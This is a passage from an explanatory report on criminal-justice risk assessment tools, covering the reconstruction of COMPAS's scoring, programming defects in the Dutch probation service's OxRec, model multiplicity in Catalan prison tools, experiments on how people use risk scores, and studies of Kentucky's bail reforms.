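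Researchers built the model in the simulation for the study, and no court was using it, so its gains cannot be credited to COMPAS or the PSA. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the PSA's recommendations on their own tended to do worse than the judge in one Wisconsin county. They could make this comparison despite the missing outcomes because they had shown the judge the recommendations in randomly selected cases. New York later got its own algorithm, which the University of Chicago Crime Lab built with support from the nonprofit Criminal Justice Agency, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge. That tool needs its own evaluation, particularly because the state changed its bail law in 2019 and judges no longer face the same choices as in 2008 to 2013.

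The New York studies give a court good reason to think that better predictions could mean fewer people in jail or fewer missed hearings. But the judges in these studies had not seen the model's scores, so the studies do not show how much of that improvement a court would get by buying a tool.

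## Inspecting the tool itself: rebuilt formulas and faulty software

When a court buys a risk assessment tool, somebody has to check that the software calculates what its makers describe. Outsiders studying COMPAS could only work backwards from its scores. In the Netherlands, inspectors read the source code of a tool whose formula was public and found that the probation service had been running the tool incorrectly for seven years.

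### Rebuilding COMPAS from its scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, started from the vendor's own guide for practitioners, which prints an equation for the violence score:

raw score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is a secret weight that can differ from term to term. The last three terms are subscales that combine the answers to several questions. The raw score is then converted to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

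The team took ProPublica's Broward County files and added probation records from the county clerk. This gave them most of the criminal history items but no answers about work, education or drugs. An ordinary regression on incomplete data can mislead, because the estimated effect of age will include the effects of any missing answers that vary with age, so they looked instead at the lowest score at each age.

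According to the guide, only the two age terms can lower a score, so the lowest score at any age should belong to someone first arrested at that age who has no points on any subscale. If the equation were right, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. The team estimates that going from age 20 to 30 lowers the raw score for general reoffending by 0.56, while going from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.21. For the violence score, the team estimates that each year up to about age 22 counts nearly eight times as much as each year after 48. The team fitted each curve to data from about 100 people, and only the vendor can confirm the result.

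They then subtracted the effect of age from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. Even flexible machine learning models predicted it poorly, and they concluded that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. Adding race to the models barely improved the predictions.

Rudin and colleagues challenged the regression behind ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. To adjust for age, ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age bands. If Black defendants were younger on average within a band, the regression could have attributed to race a difference that came from age. This weakens the 45% figure but does not affect the false positive rates, which ProPublica counted directly. However, Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

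### The vendor's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the guide's equation was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues quoted and disputed this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). They took it as a sign that COMPAS does use a nonlinear function of age, which seems fair, since the company did not defend the linear one. Practitioners could not have known that the equation was not literal.

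The vendor had the stronger argument about criminal history. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the team had counted charges. When the team repeated the analysis with arrests, it found a clearer link to criminal history and accepted that cleaner records might reveal the link fully. The weak link it found earlier may therefore be due more to its data than to COMPAS.

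Jackson and Mendoza also objected to the charge of secrecy, because every agency that uses COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the agency is not the person being scored. They also reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

### Errors in the answers

A secret formula makes data-entry mistakes harder to find. Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they warn that, with more than 100 questions, an error rate of 1% could put several wrong entries on almost every form. If errors are independent, a form with 137 questions would have 1.4 on average, and about a quarter of forms would have none. Many errors would also not affect a risk score. The violence score uses up to 26 of the questions, so about 23% of those scores would rely on at least one wrong entry. Those 26 questions may be consistent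 with equivant's count of six inputs, because one input can be a subscale built from a dozen questions.

The team also found people with long records and the lowest possible violence score. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. A typing error could explain the score, but so could old age, because age counts heavily. Only the company and its customers can recalculate the score. Such errors can also keep people in prison. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the article, describes the case of a Mr Rodríguez, whom a parole board turned down because of an error.

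The most serious case the team cites involved a simple scoring system with a public formula. Someone in California entered a criminal history figure far below the true one, and the defendant went free and murdered a bystander before trial.

### Whether courts need secret models

Rudin and colleagues argue that courts gain nothing from secrecy, because simple published models predict just as well. Their rejoinder gives an example of a rule found by a program that searches for short rules. The rule predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend using this rule, but anyone can see what it does and criticise it. They cite several studies, some using the Broward data, in which models of this kind predicted as well as complex machine learning models.

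More recent evidence comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) compared it with two possible replacements: a model made of many decision trees, which an outside audit had recommended, and a simple points system. They tested all three on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom committed a new offence and returned to prison for it within five years. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct ratings among people who returned and the share among people who did not, so guessing scores 50%. The complex model scored 70.7% and the points system 70.0%. RisCanvi, which is also a fairly simple formula, scored 55.3% and missed 84% of those who returned.

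One reasonable objection is that a simple model can also be a bad one, as RisCanvi's poor result shows. Another is that COMPAS has many scales for different purposes, including some that identify a person's needs, and comparisons of risk scores do not test those. Rudin and colleagues answer that the company has not shown that its theory improves results, or that it needs the private facts it asks for, such as whether a person's mother was ever arrested.

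Companies also need some reward for developing tools. Rudin and colleagues reply that academics will build them at no cost to the justice system. But a court still has to write, test and maintain software to run a free formula, and the Dutch probation service made its mistakes in that work.

### OxRec: a public formula and a faulty program

OxRec estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford derived its weights from 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, and published the formula in peer-reviewed journals. Before the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people. It ranked their risk less accurately than it had ranked that of Swedish prisoners (an AUC of 0.68, against 0.75) and overstated it, so the developers scaled down everyone's estimate. Dutch probation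 staff had to use OxRec whenever they advised prosecutors or courts about a person, and ran it more than 43,500 times a year.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, describes three defects in the service's program:

1. OxRec has one formula for people in detention and another for everyone else, and the program had swapped them. It overstated the risk of people who were not detained and understated the risk of people who were.
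2. The program treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people got the right formula by accident.
3. In the calculation for general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571. In this kind of model the weight is an exponent, so drug misuse multiplied the rate of reoffending by 1.67 (e^0.512) when it should have been 1.77 (e^0.571).

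The first two defects partly hid each other. A programmer who corrected only the swap would have started giving short-term prisoners the wrong formula.

The service had also left out two factors that the original formula uses. To avoid discrimination, it did not ask about migration background. It gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for having one, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch test data lacked this information. This understated the risk of people who had such an illness. Removing a factor properly requires re-estimating all the other weights, which nobody did. The service also defined 11 of the 13 remaining factors differently from the developers. For example, volunteering counted as having a job in the Netherlands, but only paid work had counted in Sweden.

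### How far the ratings were off

The inspectors found the defects by comparing the source code and design documents with the published formula. The program's version history showed that the defects dated from 2018. To measure their effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each result both correctly and as the service's program did.

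| Risk category | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The predicted percentage was always wrong, but the category changed only if the error crossed a boundary. For general reoffending, "medium" runs from 30% to 50%, so someone whose risk should have been 52% but came out as 47% dropped from high to medium, while someone who went from 42% to 37% stayed at medium. The program's understatements of this risk averaged 4.9 percentage points, and its overstatements averaged 6.2. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

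About 21% of general ratings and 6% of violent ratings were in the wrong category, but these are percentages of possible combinations of answers, not of people. A combination that describes nobody counts as much as one that describes thousands. The percentages also include the effect of the two omitted facts, although the justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), attributes them to the programming defects alone. Most errors in the simulation understated the risk, but the swap overstated it for people who were not detained. If those people made up most of the real caseload, ratings that were too high could have been more common in practice than ratings that were too low.

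### Seven years without a check

The developers' Dutch study had tested the formula before the service began using its own program. The service did not validate OxRec again after that, according to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, and had too few software tests to catch the mistakes. No person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and each of the three organisations that make up the service had only part of the necessary knowledge. Staff saw OxRec's percentage but not the weights behind it. They often never learned whether a person had reoffended, so they could not easily notice a pattern of bad predictions.

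In 2020 the professor Gijs van Dijck publicly criticised OxRec, arguing that one of its inputs, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that this input changed the result by only 0–2% on average, and a minister defended it in parliament. They were all discussing the published formula, but the service was running a different one. The inspectors later sided with van Dijck, partly because an input with so little effect is hard to justify.

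Training materials told staff that OxRec was reliable and should be taken seriously. A training podcast compared staff's own judgement to tossing a coin. It also said that if OxRec rated someone low risk but a staff member thought medium, they could check whether the percentage was only one or two points below the boundary and adjust their judgement accordingly. With average errors of around five points, a gap that small meant very little.

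Under other guidance, OxRec was only meant to support professional judgement, and staff could depart from its result if they gave reasons. But the software showed them that result immediately before asking for their own conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, their conclusions matched OxRec's 78% of the time, though nobody can tell how often they would have matched if staff had not seen the result first.

The inspectors found no programming defects in three other tools, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. These tools add up whole-number points, and staff can see the points for each answer. This supports the case for simple tools, although the service had no evidence that two of the three work on Dutch offenders.

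### The pause and the advice nobody can trace

The inspectors warned the service's board in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, when the ministry sent the inspectors' report to parliament. The inspectors thought the service should repair every defect quickly or stop using the tool, but the service had told them stopping would seriously disrupt its work. During the pause, staff assess risk with a structured questionnaire and have a colleague check the result. The service plans to verify the whole program before using OxRec again.

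In its letter, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says that nobody can establish afterwards whether the errors changed any advice, because the advice rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed. That is true of the advice, but the scores can probably be reconstructed. The inspectors mention that the service has collected data since 2018 that it could have used to retrain OxRec, so it may be able to recalculate many of the original scores and identify the people placed in the wrong category. It still could not know whether a staff member who saw "medium" would have given different advice after seeing "high", or whether the judge would then have decided differently. The inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments, so the scores did reach the courts.

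In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people demonstrably and wrongly punished more heavily because of algorithmic estimates. In March the state secretary answered no in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), citing the ministry's letter. That letter explains that the effects cannot be traced, so the state secretary's answer is not evidence that no such cases occurred. The state secretary also repeated the ministry's promise to update parliament in autumn 2026.

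### Seventy-eight models, one prisoner

Even a correctly programmed tool is only one of many its makers could have chosen. After comparing RisCanvi with its possible replacements, Singh and Castillo measured how much a person's rating depends on that choice. Their data covered 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They searched for points systems almost as accurate as the best one they had found, with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They kept 78, many of which gave quite different weights to the same facts.

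All 78 models gave matching ratings for about 70% of the people in the test group. Two models picked at random gave the same person the same rating 91% of the time. The second figure is higher because one differing rating is enough to exclude a person from the 70%, even if the other 77 ratings match.

The Catalan models could have agreed much less often. If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of the time and their errors are spread as evenly as possible across people, two of them will agree only about 54% of the time. The Catalan models agreed far more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. They disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff between low and high risk.

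For someone in the disputed 30%, the rating can depend on which model the government adopted. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, a policy Castillo (2026) summarized as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". Compared with a single points system, this policy reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. In a test group of this size, about 200 fewer people would be wrongly rated high risk, and about 77 more who later returned to prison would be rated low risk.

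Part of that improvement may simply reflect a bias in the training data. For people released between 2015 and 2018, the data included those who had returned to prison but not those who had stayed out, because five years had not yet passed since their release. This probably made the models overpredict returns, and any policy that lowered scores would help correct that. A higher cutoff on a single model might have produced some of the same improvement. Singh and Castillo also caution that their results come from one prison system and one type of model.

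### A published formula and a verified system

With a published formula, an outsider can work out what a person's score should be. To verify the system, someone has to compare that score with the one the program produced. The Dutch service could have made this comparison in 2018 by calculating a few scores by hand, including those of one person in long-term detention and one who was not detained. Because the swap affected both groups, even this small test would probably have exposed it.

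The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid recommends checking the software again after every change to an algorithm, since a correction can introduce a new mistake. This check requires access to the code or to complete sets of inputs and outputs, which the reviewers had when they found the coding errors in PATTERN. It would not catch the mistyped record in California, where the program correctly processed a wrong number. To find errors like that, someone has to compare the entries with the original court records. The defendant is often best placed to spot a mistake, but needs to see what was entered.

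## Laboratory experiments and interviews: how people take in a score

A score usually affects a case only through the person who reads it. To study how people use scores, some researchers ask volunteers or judges to assess defendants on paper. Others interview officials or observe them at work.

### Online volunteers and COMPAS

People with no training may be able to predict new crimes about as well as COMPAS does. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, based this claim on an experiment with 400 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, describe and repeat the experiment. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from ProPublica's Broward County files, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current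 charge, and number of prior adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned immediately whether they were right.

The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. About 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so predicting no new arrest for everyone would have been right 52% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of prior convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS.

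In its reply, equivant suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their formula on the same data. This can make a formula look more accurate than it is, because it fits the quirks of one set of people. Lin and colleagues fitted their own model to 6,214 Broward defendants and tested it on 1,000 others. It used the same few facts the volunteers saw and was right 68% of the time. A simple formula can therefore match COMPAS in Broward County. But a formula fitted to one county has an advantage there over a tool built for many places, so equivant's demand for a test elsewhere was reasonable.

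The comparison with people also depends on whether their predictions are pooled. Dressel and Farid collected about 20 predictions for each defendant. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, argue that people matched COMPAS only when the researchers pooled those predictions, and that individuals did worse than the tool. Pooling usually helps because some people's mistakes cancel out. A judge normally decides alone, so the individual figure is more relevant.

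### Removing the feedback

Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made prediction unusually easy. Participants saw a short list of relevant facts, predicted an event that happened to almost half the defendants, and learned the outcome after every case. Judges get long, messy files and may never learn what a defendant did next.

The team collected 32,250 predictions from 645 new participants, who estimated the chance of arrest as a percentage instead of answering yes or no. It randomly assigned participants to learn the outcome after each case or to receive no feedback. The table shows each method's accuracy on the Broward defendants, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of arrest.

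| | Any new arrest | New arrest for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who had one | 48% | 11% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 68% | 89% |

On the original question, participants did only two percentage points worse without the feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the feedback probably explains why the volunteers did so well, but these figures do little to support that explanation.

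Feedback mattered far more for predictions of violence. The researchers repeatedly told participants that only 11% of defendants had a new violent arrest, but participants without feedback still predicted violence far too often. They were wrong in about 40 of every 100 predictions. At most 11 of those errors could be missed arrests, so at least 29 were false alarms about the 89 people with no violent arrest. COMPAS's 89% accuracy was no better than predicting no violence for anyone.

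This result also suggests that flaws in the Broward records may have affected Dressel and Farid's finding. ProPublica's mistake over the two-year cutoff inflated the share of people with a new arrest, bringing it closer to half, which may have made the task easier for participants.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether more information helped. They wrote longer descriptions of people in two groups whom officials had assessed with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk tool, covering ten of its risk factors, including work and drug use. In one group, 9% of people on probation later went back to custody. Participants who read the long descriptions and got no feedback ranked these people by risk. The half they ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and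 80% when ranked by the team's own model.

With short descriptions, participants ranked people about as well as the tools did. The extra facts in the long descriptions did not confuse participants but helped them little, while the model improved. Even the long descriptions contained only facts relevant to risk, so the experiment may still overstate how well a judge would do when reading a real file.

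Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their own estimates of risk and later tell them what happened. They expect this to reduce overestimates, but think it would be harder to improve how well judges rank defendants.

### Predictions with advice

Green and Chen tested whether seeing a score improves people's predictions. They built a tool from records of 47,141 people whom US courts had released before trial. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of tools in use. They then asked 554 Mechanical Turk participants to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Each participant assessed 25 defendants, giving estimates in steps of ten percentage points. Green and Chen randomly assigned 304 participants to see the tool's estimate and 250 to predict without it.

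Participants earned more for accurate estimates, according to the formula

reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person missed court or had a new arrest and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% for someone who did neither earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. False positives in the table are estimates above the researchers' 50% threshold for people who did neither.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
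|---|---|---|
| Participants without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The advice helped, but participants would have done better to copy it. Only 24% of those who saw the tool's estimates did better than the tool, and 64% did worse. The rewards also show how hard the task was. Answering 50% every time would have earned 0.75, almost as much as participants without the tool earned. About 30% of people in the full data missed court or had a new arrest. If the same was true of the cases in the experiment, answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, as much as participants with the tool earned.

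To measure how far the tool moved people, Green and Chen compared three estimates for each defendant:

influence = (t − c) ÷ (r − c)

Here t is the average estimate from participants who saw the tool's estimate, c is the average from those who did not, and r is the tool's estimate. If people estimate 30% unaided and 42% after seeing a tool's estimate of 50%, the tool's influence is (42 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.6. The average in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the tool slightly more weight than their own judgement.

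When the tool's estimate was lower than the one participants made unaided, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also gave estimates above the tool's more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for white defendants (22%).

Where the tool raised participants' estimates, it raised them by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference in practice. The difference was statistically significant when Green and Chen analysed each prediction separately, but not when they averaged the estimates for each defendant. The defendants were real people, so their records differed as well as their race. Participants tended to go above the tool's estimate for people with more prior arrests and convictions,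 which the tool had already taken into account. Black defendants had longer records on average, so counting the record twice raised their estimates more.

### How often advice changes an answer

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found a weaker response to advice. They asked 103 people in the United States, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether 50 Broward defendants would commit another crime. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction, were told the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer.

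Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%) after seeing the program's advice, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. But they had already agreed with the program in 72% of cases, so most of the advice gave them no reason to change. In the 1,458 cases where they initially disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times (23%).

Counts reported by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that, among people who disagreed with the program, predictions of a new crime were at least as persuasive as predictions of no new crime. The researchers conclude that advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no new crime, but participants expected reoffending more often than the program did, so there were more disagreements of that kind to resolve. Advice that predicted no new crime reduced disagreements from 1,149 to 939, or by 18%, while advice that predicted a new crime reduced them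 from 309 to 229, or by 26%.

In further experiments, neither telling participants the outcome after each case nor paying them for correct answers made them follow the advice more, but paying them to follow it did. Each version had only 20 participants, so these experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

Green and Chen's 0.61 and this 7.6% differ partly because the studies measured influence differently. A move from 30% to 42% counts as substantial influence on a percentage scale but doesn't change a yes-or-no answer. The studies also differed in timing, with Green and Chen showing the score before people answered and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues making them commit to an answer first. If commitment makes people resist advice, software that shows the score first, as the Dutch probation service's did, may influence staff more than software that asks for their view first.

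Neither experiment could show people using better information to correct a tool, because participants knew almost nothing that the tool did not. When people in that position depart from an accurate tool's prediction, their own will usually be worse. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) raises two further problems with online studies: participants are not experts, and they make predictions but no decisions.

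### The same score for a poor and an affluent defendant

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose volunteers over judges partly because judges differ in their experience and local attitudes, which could distort a comparison. Random assignment can balance those differences in studies of judges as well. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) randomly gave 340 judges one of four versions of a fictional drug case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison.

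In some versions the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in others a computer technician with a degree. Half the versions included risk assessment information, which was the same for both men. The table gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison, as reported in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

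| | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The information raised the poor defendant's chance of going to jail or prison by 15 percentage points and lowered the affluent defendant's by about the same amount. The average across the two men stayed at about 53%, so a study that tracked only the overall rate would have found no effect.

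Skeem and her co-authors had tentatively expected risk information to affect both defendants alike. They now suggest that judges may see poverty as a partial excuse when thinking about blame, but as a sign of future crime when thinking about risk. Risk information could shift judges' attention from blame to risk. This would explain the reversal, but the experiment did not measure what judges were thinking.

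If the judges were evenly divided, about 85 read each version, and each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, but the reversal's true size could be much smaller or larger than measured.

In the invented case, the two men differed only in their circumstances. In court records, poor and affluent defendants also differ in their lawyers, charges and past convictions, so a researcher could not easily tell which difference mattered. But the researchers chose a case that could reasonably have led to either probation or incarceration, with a defendant of moderate to high risk. They expect a weaker effect in real courtrooms, where judges know more about the case and meet the defendant. The experiment also cannot show how many real cases could as reasonably go either way.

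### Judges who ignored a tool

The judges in that experiment received the risk information in the case file, but a judge in a working court may never look at it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a sentencing tool the state introduced in July 2020. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case where it had changed what they did.

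The tool adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions to give a score from 0 to 18, but judges do not see the score. For people at low or high risk, the sentencing form displays "Additional Information", which means that the judge should consider ordering a background report. For everyone else it displays "NA". A judge who sees "Additional Information" can't tell whether the tool rated the defendant low or high risk.

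The commission originally planned to show judges the score and how it compared with other people's. It removed both after years of opposition, including more than 100 mostly hostile public comments, many of them about racial bias. The remaining tool was meant only to influence when judges ordered reports, and none of the judges wanted to change when they did so. Some ordered a report after every trial and others almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep people in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

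Many judges did not know where the recommendation appeared. One did not believe the county used such a tool, and so phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Pruss doubts that hostility to algorithms explains the result, although about half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". A small majority supported risk tools at some stage of a case, and many wanted more information, including an explanation of how the tool worked. Some strong supporters of risk assessment ignored this tool because their county's reports already included a more detailed tool from Ohio.

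Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. Pruss thinks they were probably more interested in risk tools than most judges. If so, typical judges may use the tool even less. The judges' accounts are supported by the commission's data, which show no change in how often judges ordered reports. A researcher could not have told from those data alone whether judges had rejected the advice or never seen it. The interviews show which happened, but they reveal little about how judges respond to a score, because these judges did not get one.

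Knowledge of risk tools is also limited outside Pennsylvania. In a survey of judges in Virginia, only 29% said they were very familiar with the state's tool.

### Extreme scores and unused software

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead uses word-for-word transcripts of discussions in which child welfare staff decided whether the government should intervene in a family. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm relied too much on a family's history or on particular risk factors.

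Ignoring middling scores can be sensible, since they barely change the estimate of a family's risk. But one should matter to someone who was about to treat the family as an emergency.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a similar pattern in what staff did during a 14-month randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, they arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. A score can therefore improve decisions even if staff use only part of its range. Judges deciding on punishment or release may respond differently from child protection staff, who are deciding whether to help or remove a child.

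Lawyers may not open the software at all. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders a program that predicts a client's sentence. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the program predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences.

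In interviews, lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the program would help enough to be worth the trouble. Some distrusted it because it lacked facts they knew about the client, even though its predictions were better than theirs. An experiment on paper would have missed this problem because it shows every participant the prediction. Interviews only before the launch would also have missed it, since the lawyers had said they wanted the program.

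## Studies of courts that adopted scores

Courts often adopt risk scores in the hope of jailing fewer people, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Few courts randomly choose which cases get scores, so researchers have to use other comparisons to estimate what judges would have done without them, such as decisions made before a new law or defendants who fell just below a cutoff.

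### Kentucky: a rise in release that faded

Kentucky's House Bill 463, in force from June 2011, required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It also recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines what judges did after the change. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after scores became mandatory. The rise was largest for people at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

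A before-and-after comparison is doubtful mainly because the law, which was about 150 pages long, made many other changes. One provision required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That could change the mix of people who came before a judge, and therefore the release rate, even if every judge decided as before. The fading is also hard to interpret, because Kentucky kept the same scoring tool only until June 2013, so judges in 2016 were not responding to the same scores as judges in 2011.

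### Separating the recommendation from the score

The Kentucky law gave judges a score they had to consider and a recommendation on how to act on it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) set out to measure the effect of the recommendation alone, using about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

Kentucky's tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Up to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A pretrial officer phoned the judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points and decided within a few minutes. After the law took effect, judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough.

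Under the cutoff the legislature set, about 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32%. A cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched their existing practice. The recommendation therefore pushed judges toward more leniency, regardless of how much the scores added to their knowledge of risk.

A defendant with 13 points got the recommendation and one with 14 did not, although their predicted risk was almost the same. But the label also changed from moderate to high at 14 points, and people with 14 points more often had a past felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright took the gap between the two groups in the share of cases without money bail after the law and subtracted the gap from before it. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

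| Cutoff | What changes there after the law | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high | Label and recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low or moderate | Label only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

One complication remains. Judges could ignore the risk level before the law but had to consider it afterwards, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges who were hearing the label for the first time. The cutoff between low and moderate helps here because the recommendation is the same on both sides of it. The gap there before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards (7.9 ÷ 9.9), which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Albright then works out the most that the label could have contributed:

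largest possible effect of the label: 6.5 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 8.1 points

share due to judges newly hearing it: 0.20 × 8.1 ≈ 1.6 points

effect of the recommendation: between 6.2 − 1.6 = 4.6 and 6.2 points

Judges waived money bail for 16% of people just above the cutoff, so the recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in cases near the cutoff. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, the increase was about 50%, but that figure includes any effect of making the scores mandatory.

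In a second check that doesn't rely on the arithmetic, Albright looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk points. A judge can tell that these people are low risk without a tool, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study's main weakness is that it covers less than twelve weeks before the law. Estimates from that period are noisy, and the range of 4.6 to 6.2 points doesn't account for the noise. The study also ends before most of the fading that Stevenson found, so it can't show whether the effect of a recommendation lasts.

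### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have been harmless, nobody can. In Albright's model the judge compares two expected costs:

cost of waiving bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of requiring bail = chance of detention × cost of detention

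Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of staying in jail if money bail is required. If the judge gives blame for misconduct a weight of 10 and detention a weight of 4, the expected loss is 3 from waiving bail and 2 from requiring it, so the judge requires it. Then the legislature recommends leniency, and the judge can cite that recommendation if something goes wrong. If this lowers the weight of blame to 6, the expected loss from waiving bail falls to 1.8, and the judge waives it even though the estimate of risk hasn't changed.

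Some anecdotes fit this account. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. That case suggests a tool can also make leniency riskier for an official who departs from it.

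However, Kentucky's records contain no measure of blame. Judges might have followed the recommendation out of deference to the legislature, or because they had to give a reason for overriding it. In a later abstract, Albright makes the more cautious claim that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which is also consistent with these explanations.

### Virginia: scores at sentencing

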